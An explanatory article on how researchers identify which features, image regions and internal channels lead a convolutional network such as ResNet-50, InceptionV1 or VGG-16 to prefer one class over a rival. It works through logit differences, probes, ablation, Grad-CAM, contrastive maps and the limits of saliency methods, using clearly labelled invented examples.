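# How Researchers Find the Features a Convolutional Network Uses to Tell Classes Apart

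## What does it mean to tell two classes apart by a feature?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model most often used to assign an image to one of a fixed list of classes. A training algorithm adjusts the network's millions of numerical weights until its labels mostly agree with the labels people gave to a large set of example images. Because no programmer writes the classification rules, anyone who wants to know which regularities the trained network uses has to work them out from its weights.

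The features a network uses to tell classes apart are sometimes the wrong ones. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites the case of pneumonia-recognition networks that based their predictions on metal tokens that particular hospitals placed in their chest X-rays. These networks could label those hospitals' X-rays correctly, but the tokens were useless for recognising pneumonia anywhere else. Such features are easier to find when the question is narrow, so researchers often compare two classes at a time, asking, for example, why the network answered "wok" rather than "frying pan".

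### From pixels to scores

Research in this area often uses the ImageNet dataset and two networks, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. InceptionV1 is a 22-layer convolutional classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. ResNet-50, which Microsoft researchers introduced a year later, has 50 layers and shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output.

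An image enters a convolutional network as a grid of pixels. The first convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products. The network then passes the sum through a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. The output of one filter across all positions is called a channel, and each number in it is an activation, which is high where the image matches the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its filters to these channels instead of to pixels, so deeper channels respond to larger and more complicated things. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels at its last stage, according to *Shape or Texture* (2021).

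Up to this point, each activation corresponds to a location in the image. Global average pooling, which *Bounded logit attention* (2021) describes as part of the standard architecture, replaces each channel's map with its mean, leaving one number per channel. A final linear layer turns these numbers into a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities.

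Transformers, which came from language processing, are now common in vision too. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe how many interpretability researchers started with vision models such as InceptionV1 and then moved on to transformers. Researchers still test methods on convolutional networks, partly because so many earlier findings concern the same few public models that new results can be compared with them. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) points out another reason, which is that convolutional networks share many architectural features with biological visual systems.

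### The difference between two scores

Write $h_k$ for the pooled activation of channel $k$, $w_{A,k}$ for the weight that connects it to class A, and $b_A$ for a constant, the bias, that belongs to the class. The logit of class A is

$$z_A = \sum_k w_{A,k}\,h_k + b_A.$$

Subtracting the same expression for class B gives the logit difference:

$$z_A - z_B = \sum_k (w_{A,k} - w_{B,k})\,h_k + (b_A - b_B).$$

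The formula is exact, and each term of the sum is one channel's contribution to the distinction. The sign of the total determines which of the two classes scores higher. Softmax preserves this order because the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{z_A - z_B}$. The shared denominator cancels, so the other 998 ImageNet classes don't affect the comparison.

This example uses a photograph of noodles in a pan and a network with only three units before its last layer. It draws on a real finding about InceptionV1, but the network and all its numbers are invented. Both class biases are zero.

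| Unit | Activation | Wok weight | Frying-pan weight | Adds to wok logit | Adds to frying-pan logit | Adds to difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Metal pan | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Long handle | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Total | | | | 4.4 | 3.9 | +0.5 |

The logit for "wok" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "frying pan", which makes "wok" about 1.65 times as probable. The metal pan adds the most to both logits, but it adds the same amount to each, so it doesn't help tell the two classes apart. Without the noodles, the logits would be 2.6 for "wok" and 3.3 for "frying pan", and the network would choose "frying pan".

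So the reasons for a class can be quite different from the reasons for that class over a rival. *VisionLogic* (2025) ranks features by their contribution to the predicted class alone and looks for a compact set that reproduces the prediction. On the fictional network, that procedure would pick the metal pan first and the noodles second. This is a valid account of why the network chose "wok" out of all the classes (the metal might be enough to rule out "plate", for example), but why it chose "wok" over one particular rival is a different question.

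Real networks show the same effect, though less cleanly. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) studied how a ResNet-50 separates beagles from English foxhounds. They reduced the activations just before the last layer to ten "concepts", which are recurring combinations of channels in beagle images, and divided the logit difference among them. One concept that ranked high for "beagle" in general mattered much less for telling beagles from foxhounds. Another favoured the foxhound, even though it came from beagle images. Several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects on the difference partly cancelled. Visser and colleagues interpret these as evidence for hounds or dogs in general. The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and in that comparison more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle". To check the rankings, they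 removed concepts across 202 pairs of classes and found that removing the highest-ranked ones changed the logit difference more than removing random ones.

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) maps the image evidence for three kinds of elephant. The maps look much alike when each is made for a class's logit. Unlike the logits, the probabilities depend on the competing classes, and their maps single out the ears.

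A feature's contribution depends on the baseline against which its activation is measured. The noodles' contribution of 1.2 uses a baseline of zero. If the unit gives 1.5 for a typical photograph of cookware (another invented number), the noodles in this picture contribute only 0.6 × (2.0 − 1.5) = 0.3 more than usual. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) defines a concept's contribution as a fixed weight factor times the difference between its amount in the image and its amount in an artificial baseline, chosen where the network's prediction is highly uncertain. No baseline is inherently the right one, so a contribution can't be interpreted unless its baseline is stated.

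### Present, represented, relied on

When people say that a network "uses the noodles", they may mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the next. The first is that the photograph contains noodles, which anyone can check by looking. The second is that the network represents the noodles, so its activations differ in a regular way between images with noodles and images without them. The third is that the network's decision relies on the noodles, so changing its representation of them changes the output.

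Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a network represents a property. They freeze the network, record its activations for many images, and train a simple classifier to predict the property from those activations. If the probe beats chance on new images, the property is decodable. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) define representation this way. They probed ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, before training, when the weights were still random. Colour, shape and texture were all decodable above chance from the upper layers, and colour was decodable perfectly. On images of large letters made up of small letters, a probe on the untrained ResNet-50 identified either the large or the small letter with about 25% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Because a network with random weights has not learned to tell any classes apart,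 decodability alone cannot be evidence that a network uses a property to do so.

Even after training, a network can encode a feature that has little effect on how it classifies images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When their ResNet-50 named either the shape or the texture correctly, it named the shape only 28.4% of the time. Yet a probe on its last convolutional output recovered the shape in 66.2% of cases and the texture in 80.9%, with chance at 6.25%. Shape was decoded less accurately after the pooling step, so some of the shape information never reaches the last layer in usable form. Much of the rest apparently reaches it but has little effect on the classification.

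The formula for the logit difference makes it fairly clear how that can happen. Whether the network represents a feature depends on the activations $h$, but whether the last layer relies on it also depends on the weights $w_A - w_B$. A probe applies a new set of weights to the same activations.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, where 95% of the training images match waterbirds with water and landbirds with land. A ResNet-50 classified 73.8% of images correctly in the group where it did worst, and 93.7% when the birds were on a plain grey background. When every training image had the matching background, worst-group accuracy was only 38.4%, but accuracy on the grey background was 94%. So the network had learned what the birds look like, but the background was overriding that information. The researchers then retrained only the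 last layer, on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the bird, and worst-group accuracy improved greatly.

That is strong evidence that the fault lay largely in the weighting, but it doesn't show that the last layer was the only problem. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also tested the method on medical data and found that it could help the worst group while the network remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

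Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this problem and its reverse in vision transformers that count objects, though the findings may not carry over unchanged to convolutional networks. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the image patches that contained the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from these vectors, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

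### Changing the activations

Evidence of reliance must therefore come from interventions. Ablation sets a unit's activation to a fixed value and measures how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes zero ablation from mean ablation, which replaces the activation with the unit's average over a dataset. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether a network relies on a unit. In the fictional network, setting the noodle activation to zero changes the label, but setting it to the invented typical value of 1.5 leaves "wok" ahead by 0.2.

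Patching replaces an activation with the one that the same network produces for another image. Suppose the long-handle unit has an activation of 2 for a photograph of an ordinary frying pan. Copying that value into the noodle picture, and changing nothing else, moves the logit difference from 0.5 to −0.2. The advantage of patching is that the network really does produce the new value, though perhaps never together with the other activations in the noodle picture.

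Blank values can mislead in images too. Kirichenko and colleagues also used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a second object below. They note that blacking out the digit may not stop a network from relying on it, because an empty square has few white pixels and so resembles a 1.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, from its causal role, which is what it computes. Even an intervention that cleanly flips the predicted class therefore leaves the component's role uncertain. For example, a unit that responds to any tangle of thin curved lines would score the same on the noodle test as one that responds only to noodles.

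The label "noodles" is a guess about a unit, and many units don't fit a single label. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, such as noodles and shoelaces, so ablating it removes both. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap. (A direction is a weighted combination of channels.) In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) also require that the features remain approximately recoverable. They point to ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50 that computes 1,000 logits from 512 dimensions. ResNet-50 has more channels than classes at that point, but the number of useful features can exceed the number of classes.

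An adversarial perturbation changes the image instead. The change is usually too small to see, and it is computed to alter the predicted class without changing the label a person would give. In the example, it would only have to shift the logit difference by a little over 0.5. Stevinson and colleagues trace some of this vulnerability to overlapping features. Their image experiments used vision transformers.

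### Why the last layer is the easy case

The arithmetic so far depends on the last layer being linear. Each activation feeding into that layer contributes to the logits through one fixed weight per class, the same for every photograph. An activation in an earlier layer passes through later filters and their cut-offs at zero, so its effect on the logits depends on which other activations are present.

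A toy example, again with invented numbers, shows the problem. Suppose a later unit adds two earlier activations, subtracts 3, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With both activations at 2, the output is 1. Ablating either one to zero lowers the output to 0, a loss of 1. Ablating both also lowers it by 1. The separate effects add up to 2, twice the original output, and no table like the one for the wok would resolve this discrepancy.

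A given image determines which units in a network are above their cut-offs. *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (2019) uses this to describe a deep network's response to that image as a linear map plus contributions from the biases. The map depends on the image, so weights that explain the response to one photograph of a wok may not explain the response to another.

Integrated Gradients, a common way around this, raises all the activations together from a baseline to their actual values and adds up each one's influence along the way. In the toy case, the later unit outputs zero for the first three quarters of the path, and over the last quarter each input gets a share of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The shares now sum to the true output of 1, and the method guarantees a correct sum in general, up to numerical error. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with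 Contribution Decomposition* applies the method to channels throughout ResNet-50, dividing up the top logit for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The equal split is a convention, though, and ablation would have assigned each input the full 1.

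## Which parts of an image favour one class over the other?

It is harder to attribute a class's score to pixels than to the channels of the last layer, because every other layer of the network lies between the pixels and those channels. Researchers often try anyway, since a map laid over the photograph is easy to read. These maps are usually called saliency maps, and most show how much each part of the image matters to the score of a single class.

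### Covering parts of the image

The most direct method is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded, at each position, the probability that an eight-layer ImageNet classifier gave to the correct class. One photograph showed a Pomeranian dog with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the predicted class became "tennis ball".

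This shows that the face favours "Pomeranian" over "tennis ball". It doesn't show that the face favours "Pomeranian" over "Keeshond", a similar breed, because covering it might lower both scores equally. The fictional network with the photograph of noodles makes the difference visible. Suppose that a grey patch over an object sets that object's unit to zero and leaves the other units alone:

| Covered | Wok logit | Frying-pan logit | Difference |
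|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| Noodles | 2.6 | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Metal pan | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Long handle | 4.2 | 3.0 | +1.2 |

An occlusion map for "wok" would be strongest over the metal pan. A map of the difference between the two classes' logits would be blank there, positive over the noodles and negative over the handle. This second map would need no extra runs of the network, because each run produces both logits.

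Occlusion needs a separate run of the network for each position of the square, and the result depends on the square's size and colour. It can also miss evidence that appears twice, since covering one of two woks in a picture may change the network's output very little.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

A gradient map gives, for every pixel, the rate at which a class's logit would change if that pixel changed slightly. Computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but the maps tend to look noisy. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the layers, produces sharper pictures. However, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Grad-CAM* that its maps hardly depend on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical.

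Their own method, Grad-CAM, gives up pixel detail and works at the last convolutional layer, where the channels respond to whole parts of objects but still have a position. Write $a^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the logit $z_A$ with respect to every activation in the layer. It then averages these gradients over all positions, which gives one weight per channel:

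$$\alpha_{A,k} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_A}{\partial a^k_{ij}}.$$

Next it adds up the channels at each position, using these weights, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$M_A(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_{A,k}\,a^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The result is a coarse map (a 14 × 14 grid for VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional classifier), which software enlarges and lays over the photograph. In the picture of the two animals, the "tiger cat" map highlighted only the cat, and the "boxer" map highlighted only the dog.

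In a network like ResNet-50, which averages each channel and then applies a linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position and $\alpha_{A,k}$ is simply proportional to the last-layer weight $w_{A,k}$. The sum inside the brackets then divides the logit, apart from the bias, exactly among the positions. Putting $w_{A,k} - w_{B,k}$ in place of $w_{A,k}$ divides the logit difference just as exactly. (Each position does draw on a large area of the photograph, so the location is only approximate.)

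Subtracting one finished Grad-CAM map from another can miss differences between the classes, because Grad-CAM has already set the negative values in each map to zero. If a position scores −1 for "wok" and −3 for "frying pan", both maps are zero there, although the position favours "wok" by 2.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM partly by drawing a box around the largest highlighted area and comparing it with a box that people had drawn around the object. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's boxes had an error rate of 56.5% for the top predicted class, compared with 61.1% for boxes from gradient maps. But this test only measures how well a map locates the object, and the correct box would be the same whether the object was labelled a wok or a frying pan. When two classes are both plausible for one object, the maps for both can cover all of it without showing which parts distinguish the classes.

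### Subtracting the alternative

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) starts from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the logit of one class back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Under the most common rule, each unit divides its share of the logit, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. For example, a unit with 6 points of relevance, whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1, passes 4 points back to the first and 2 to the second.

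They applied this to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (the original name of InceptionV1). For each image, they made maps for the three most probable classes and for ten classes picked at random from the top 100. The maps for each image were almost identical. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" both showed both animals.

Gu and colleagues attribute the problem to the parts of the calculation that depend only on the image. Relevance can flow back only through active units. At a max-pooling step, which keeps the largest activation in a small region, it can flow back only through the position that had that activation. The image determines both before anyone chooses a class. The choice of class affects only the weights at the top of the network, so it slightly changes how much relevance flows but not the path it takes.

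Their remedy is to cancel what the maps have in common. To explain "zebra", they make the usual map $R$ and a second map for an artificial "non-zebra" class. One way to build this class is to spread the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes and pass it back from there. Another is to reverse the sign of the zebra's last-layer weights. The contrastive map is

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\ R - R_{\text{non-zebra}}).$$

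Both maps start from the same score, so they have the same total and need no rescaling before the subtraction. Subtracting leaves the pixels that receive more relevance for "zebra" than for its opposite. In the examples, only the zebras remained, even in pictures of a zebra herd mixed with an elephant herd.

The subtraction contrasts "zebra" with everything else and does not use the elephant's map, so a feature that zebras share with one close rival could remain after the subtraction. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes still look similar, and leave finer distinctions to future work.

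They also tested the maps on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They covered a 9 × 9 patch at each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. On VGG-16, the average fall was 0.371 for ordinary relevance maps and 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions, compared with 0.081 for a random patch. Guided Backpropagation did best, at 0.448. On AlexNet, the contrastive maps did best. The contrastive maps' advantage over ordinary ones on VGG-16 is small, and the test measures only the correct class's score, so it doesn't show whether a patch separates two classes.

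In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) modify Grad-CAM to explain why the network predicted class P rather than a specified alternative, class Q. They replace the gradient of P's logit with the gradient of a training loss that measures how far the output is from a confident answer of Q. The rest of the procedure is much the same as in Grad-CAM. They average the gradients into one weight per channel and use these weights to combine the activation maps.

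A short calculation connects this to the logit difference. The loss is cross-entropy, which for target Q is $-\log p_Q$, where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. Its gradient with respect to an activation $a$ is

$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial a} - \frac{\partial z_Q}{\partial a}.$$

If the network gives P a probability close to 1, the sum is close to $\partial z_P/\partial a$, and the whole expression is close to the gradient of $z_P - z_Q$. If the probability is spread over several classes, the other classes also affect the map. This explains an odd case in the paper where P and Q are both "bull mastiff" and the photograph shows a dog and a cat. The terms for P nearly cancel, leaving mostly the evidence for other classes, so the map highlights the cat.

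Prabhushankar and colleagues' main example is a photograph of a spoonbill. Ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body shape and colour. When the map is made to show why the bird is a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, it highlights the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. Similarly, it highlights the snout for a bull mastiff rather than a boxer, and the roof for a convertible rather than a coupé. When the researchers made maps for all 999 alternatives to "bull mastiff", most were about the same, because the dog's face is as good a reason against "golf ball" as against "minibus".

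These maps are suggestive, but the evidence for them in object recognition is a handful of pictures, with no numerical test. A reader who knows how a flamingo differs from a spoonbill will find a highlighted neck convincing whether or not the network relies on it. Researchers could check this fairly easily by covering the neck and seeing whether the logit difference falls more than when they cover a patch of the same size elsewhere. Visser and colleagues ran this kind of test on their concepts for beagles and foxhounds.

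### Maps that ignore the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed the danger of judging saliency maps by eye. It compared several of them with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no information about any network or class. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed two checks. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and made a new map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. They ran the checks on Inception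 v3, a later version of InceptionV1, and on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. They compared the maps using several measures, including the correlation between their rankings of the pixels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same however many layers held random weights, and so did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from Integrated Gradients, which adds up influence along a path from a baseline, changed only partly. Their signs became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but a bird's outline was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image itself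 remains visible in the map.

Guided Backpropagation had produced the largest fall in Gu and colleagues' patch test on VGG-16. The two results are compatible because a map that traces the object's outlines will often include pixels that affect a classifier's output, even if it would trace the same outlines for any classifier.

Passing the checks proves little, because a map of pure noise would pass if the noise depended on the weights. Failing them may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the data, and repeats the weight check on artificial images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The weight check is still used, for example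 on a vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The paper interprets the low similarity between the trained and randomised networks' maps as a sign that the map shows which parts of the image the model uses, but the check can't establish that.

### Whether the highlighted pixels carry the class

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most useful ones for classification. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient and made two new datasets, one keeping only the top fraction and the other only the bottom fraction, with all other pixels set to zero. They then trained a new network on each dataset, because the original network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the accuracy on the top pixels minus the accuracy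 on the bottom ones. It would be about zero for a random ranking.

Two ordinary networks, a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a ResNet-18 trained on a ten-class version of ImageNet, had negative scores whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. This means the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the class better than those with the largest. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had positive scores.

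DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and address it with a dataset in which they know which part of each image identifies the class. One half of each image, the top or bottom at random, shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other half shows a meaningless square pattern. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they clearly relied on the digit. Yet the gradient maps of the ordinary networks highlighted both halves.

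When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top in every image, the maps highlighted only the digit. They argue that a gradient map also marks places where the evidence appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. For an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer, they proved that a solution exists in which the gradient is equally strong everywhere the evidence could have been.

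Comparing classes would not remove this problem, because the network in the proof has a single output whose sign decides between two classes, and that output already acts as a logit difference. The main results concern plain gradients, though, and don't establish how well Grad-CAM would perform.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is of little help with some common questions that the attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to the right total. The paper's main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the output for the image minus the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.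 Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over the different orders in which features could be added.

An attribution from a complete method does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. For example, suppose two models each have a single input, now at 1, with a baseline of 0. The first model's output always equals its input. The second model's output climbs from 0 to 1.5 as the input goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls to 1 as the input reaches 1. With only one input, a complete method's attribution is the difference between the outputs at the current input and at the baseline, so it is 1 for both models. Yet a slight increase in the input would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

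More generally, the theorem shows that for any two ways a model might respond near the image, there are two models that respond in those ways but receive the same attribution. A test that uses only the attribution to tell them apart therefore can't guarantee a better trade-off between false positives and false negatives than random guessing. The result also holds when the output is a logit difference, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend it from single features to groups, so comparing two classes or using larger regions doesn't avoid the problem.

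The theorem assumes that the features can vary continuously around their current values and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough for their outputs to vary freely outside that range. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition. Most importantly, the guarantee must hold for every model in the class, including models that training would never produce.

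To test whether attributions are more reliable for trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks per dataset and compared each feature's attribution with the effect of varying that feature. On images, with single pixels as features, Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, as did plain gradients and two other local methods. Changing one pixel rarely has much effect on a photograph's score, so this may be an unusually hard test, but the results give no reason to think that training solves the problem.

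Plain gradients are still accurate for small enough changes. Most attribution methods give correct results for linear models, so the calculation for the last layer is unaffected. The attributions from Integrated Gradients still add up to the guaranteed total. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. Occlusion does this for one kind of alteration, so it is one of the easier methods to defend, provided that the question is what happens when a grey square covers part of the picture.

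A more recent approach builds the map into the classifier. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train a ResNet-18 together with a second network that replaces much of each image with noise. The classifier learns to give the right answer with and without the noise. They report accuracy close to that of an ordinary classifier, and maps competitive with Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. But the method explains only classifiers trained this way, so it can't be used on an existing InceptionV1. The regions it keeps are meant to be sufficient for a prediction, and may include evidence that a rival class shares.

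### A location is not a property

Even a correct contrastive map shows only where the evidence is. If the neck favours "spoonbill" over "flamingo", the reason could be its length, curve, colour or outline against the water, and the map would be the same in each case.

Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this problem in their own maps. Grad-CAM located the cat, but the map was too coarse to show why the network had classified it as a "tiger cat" in particular. When they multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation to add detail, the cat's stripes appeared. But Guided Backpropagation produces much the same image for a network with random weights, so the stripes may be visible only because they are edges in the photograph.

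The Grad-CAM formula loses the property when it sums over channels. If one channel adds 3 to the logit difference at some position and another subtracts 3, the total is zero and the map is blank there, even though the two features have strong, opposite effects.

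## Which internal units push the decision towards one class?

Researchers can avoid the cancellation in Grad-CAM's sum by keeping the channels separate and measuring how each one affects the choice between two classes. At the last layer, they can read this effect directly from the weights. At earlier layers, they either calculate how a small change in a channel would affect the output, or switch the channel off and see how the output changes.

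### Influence on the difference between two classes

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, calculate the response. They begin by choosing a layer, a quantity to explain and a distribution of images. The quantity can be one class's score or, for a comparison, the difference between two classes' scores. A unit's influence is the gradient of this quantity with respect to the unit's activation, averaged over the distribution:

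$$I_j = \int \frac{\partial q}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{x}\,P(x)\,dx,$$

where $q$ is the quantity, $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $P(x)$ is the probability density of image $x$. If the distribution contains a single photograph, the influence is an ordinary gradient. If it covers all photographs of sports cars, the influence shows what matters for sports cars in general, although a unit that raises the quantity in half of them and lowers it in the other half may get an influence of zero.

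A unit's influence is how sensitive the output is to that unit, whereas its contribution is how much of the output it accounts for. In the fictional network with the noodle photograph, the gradient of the logit difference is 0.6 for the noodle unit, 0 for the metal-pan unit and −0.7 for the long-handle unit. The long-handle unit therefore has the largest influence in size, though it contributes only −0.7 to the logit difference for this photograph and the noodle unit contributes +1.2. The gradients are the differences between the "wok" and "frying pan" weights, so they are the same for every photograph, even one with no handle. Leino and colleagues see no reason why influences should add up to the output, and suspect that both kinds of measure are useful.

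They also prove that their formula is the only one that meets certain conditions. One is that a unit's influence in a linear model equals its coefficient. Another is that the influence depends only on how the network behaves on images from the chosen distribution. This is meant to exclude images unlike any the network normally receives, because its behaviour on them is unpredictable. Integrated Gradients can include such images, since its path from a baseline to the photograph can pass through them.

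Their main example compares the ImageNet classes "sports car" and "convertible" in VGG-16. They measured influence at the eighth of the network's 13 convolutional layers. To see what a channel responded to in a photograph, they scaled each pixel by how strongly it influenced the channel. When they explained the score for "sports car" alone, the two most influential channels picked out a wheel and the side of the car. When they explained the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the most influential channel picked out the hard top. The same happened in most of a set of photographs that the network had labelled "sports car". Convertibles have wheels too, so the wheel probably plays the same part here as the metal pan does in the fictional network.

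Leino and colleagues subtract the classes' softmax probabilities instead of their logits, which changes how much each photograph counts in an average. When the two classes share nearly all the probability, the gradient of $p_A - p_B$ is $2p_Ap_B$ times the gradient of the logit difference, $z_A - z_B$. That factor is 0.5 when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.02 when one of them is 99%. An average over many photographs therefore gives an evenly split case about 25 times as much weight as a 99% case. Subtracting logits would weight them equally, and might rank a different channel first.

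As with the spoonbill's neck, the only evidence that the channel detects a hard top is a set of pictures. A stronger test would be to switch off the channel and check whether the network starts to call sports cars convertibles.

The evidence that the measure finds important units is better for single classes. In VGG-16's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units, Leino and colleagues kept only the units with the most influence on a class and set the rest to zero. They measured recall, the share of the class's images that the network still recognised. For "chainsaw", recall was 14% with all the units, 71% with the most influential ones and 21% with the most active ones. For "pelican", it was 65%, 95% and 79%. For the other three classes, recall was also highest with the most influential units and lowest with all the units. Precision was perfect throughout, so the higher recall did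 not come from applying the label to images of other classes. As few as 1% of the units were enough to match the full network.

Some of the improvement over the full network probably comes from removing support for rival classes. Leino and colleagues also chose the number of units that gave the best recall, but they did this for both rankings, so the comparison between influence and activation seems fair. The comparison suggests that a unit can be very active in photographs of pelicans without raising the "pelican" score much.

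Another of their tests shows an advantage of internal units over pixels. They removed units in order of influence and watched the class's score fall. A ranking averaged over the class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each image. When they ranked pixels instead, using Integrated Gradients, the averaged ranking did clearly worse. This makes sense because the same channel can detect a pelican's beak wherever it appears in a photograph, while the pixels that show the beak change from image to image.

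### Switching off channels in a scene classifier

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but switching a channel off is often a large change. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) therefore used ablation, which means switching channels off and measuring the effect. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "ski resort". To name many of these channels, they compared the places where each channel was most active with the objects that a separate network had outlined.

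For each kind of scene, researchers set one channel at a time to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how accurately the network could still tell that scene from all the others. The channels whose removal reduced accuracy the most ranked as the most important. The researchers ranked the channels on training images and tested the ranking on other images, so that a channel that seemed important by chance would not inflate the results.

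The four most important channels for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues then removed whole groups of channels:

| Channels removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

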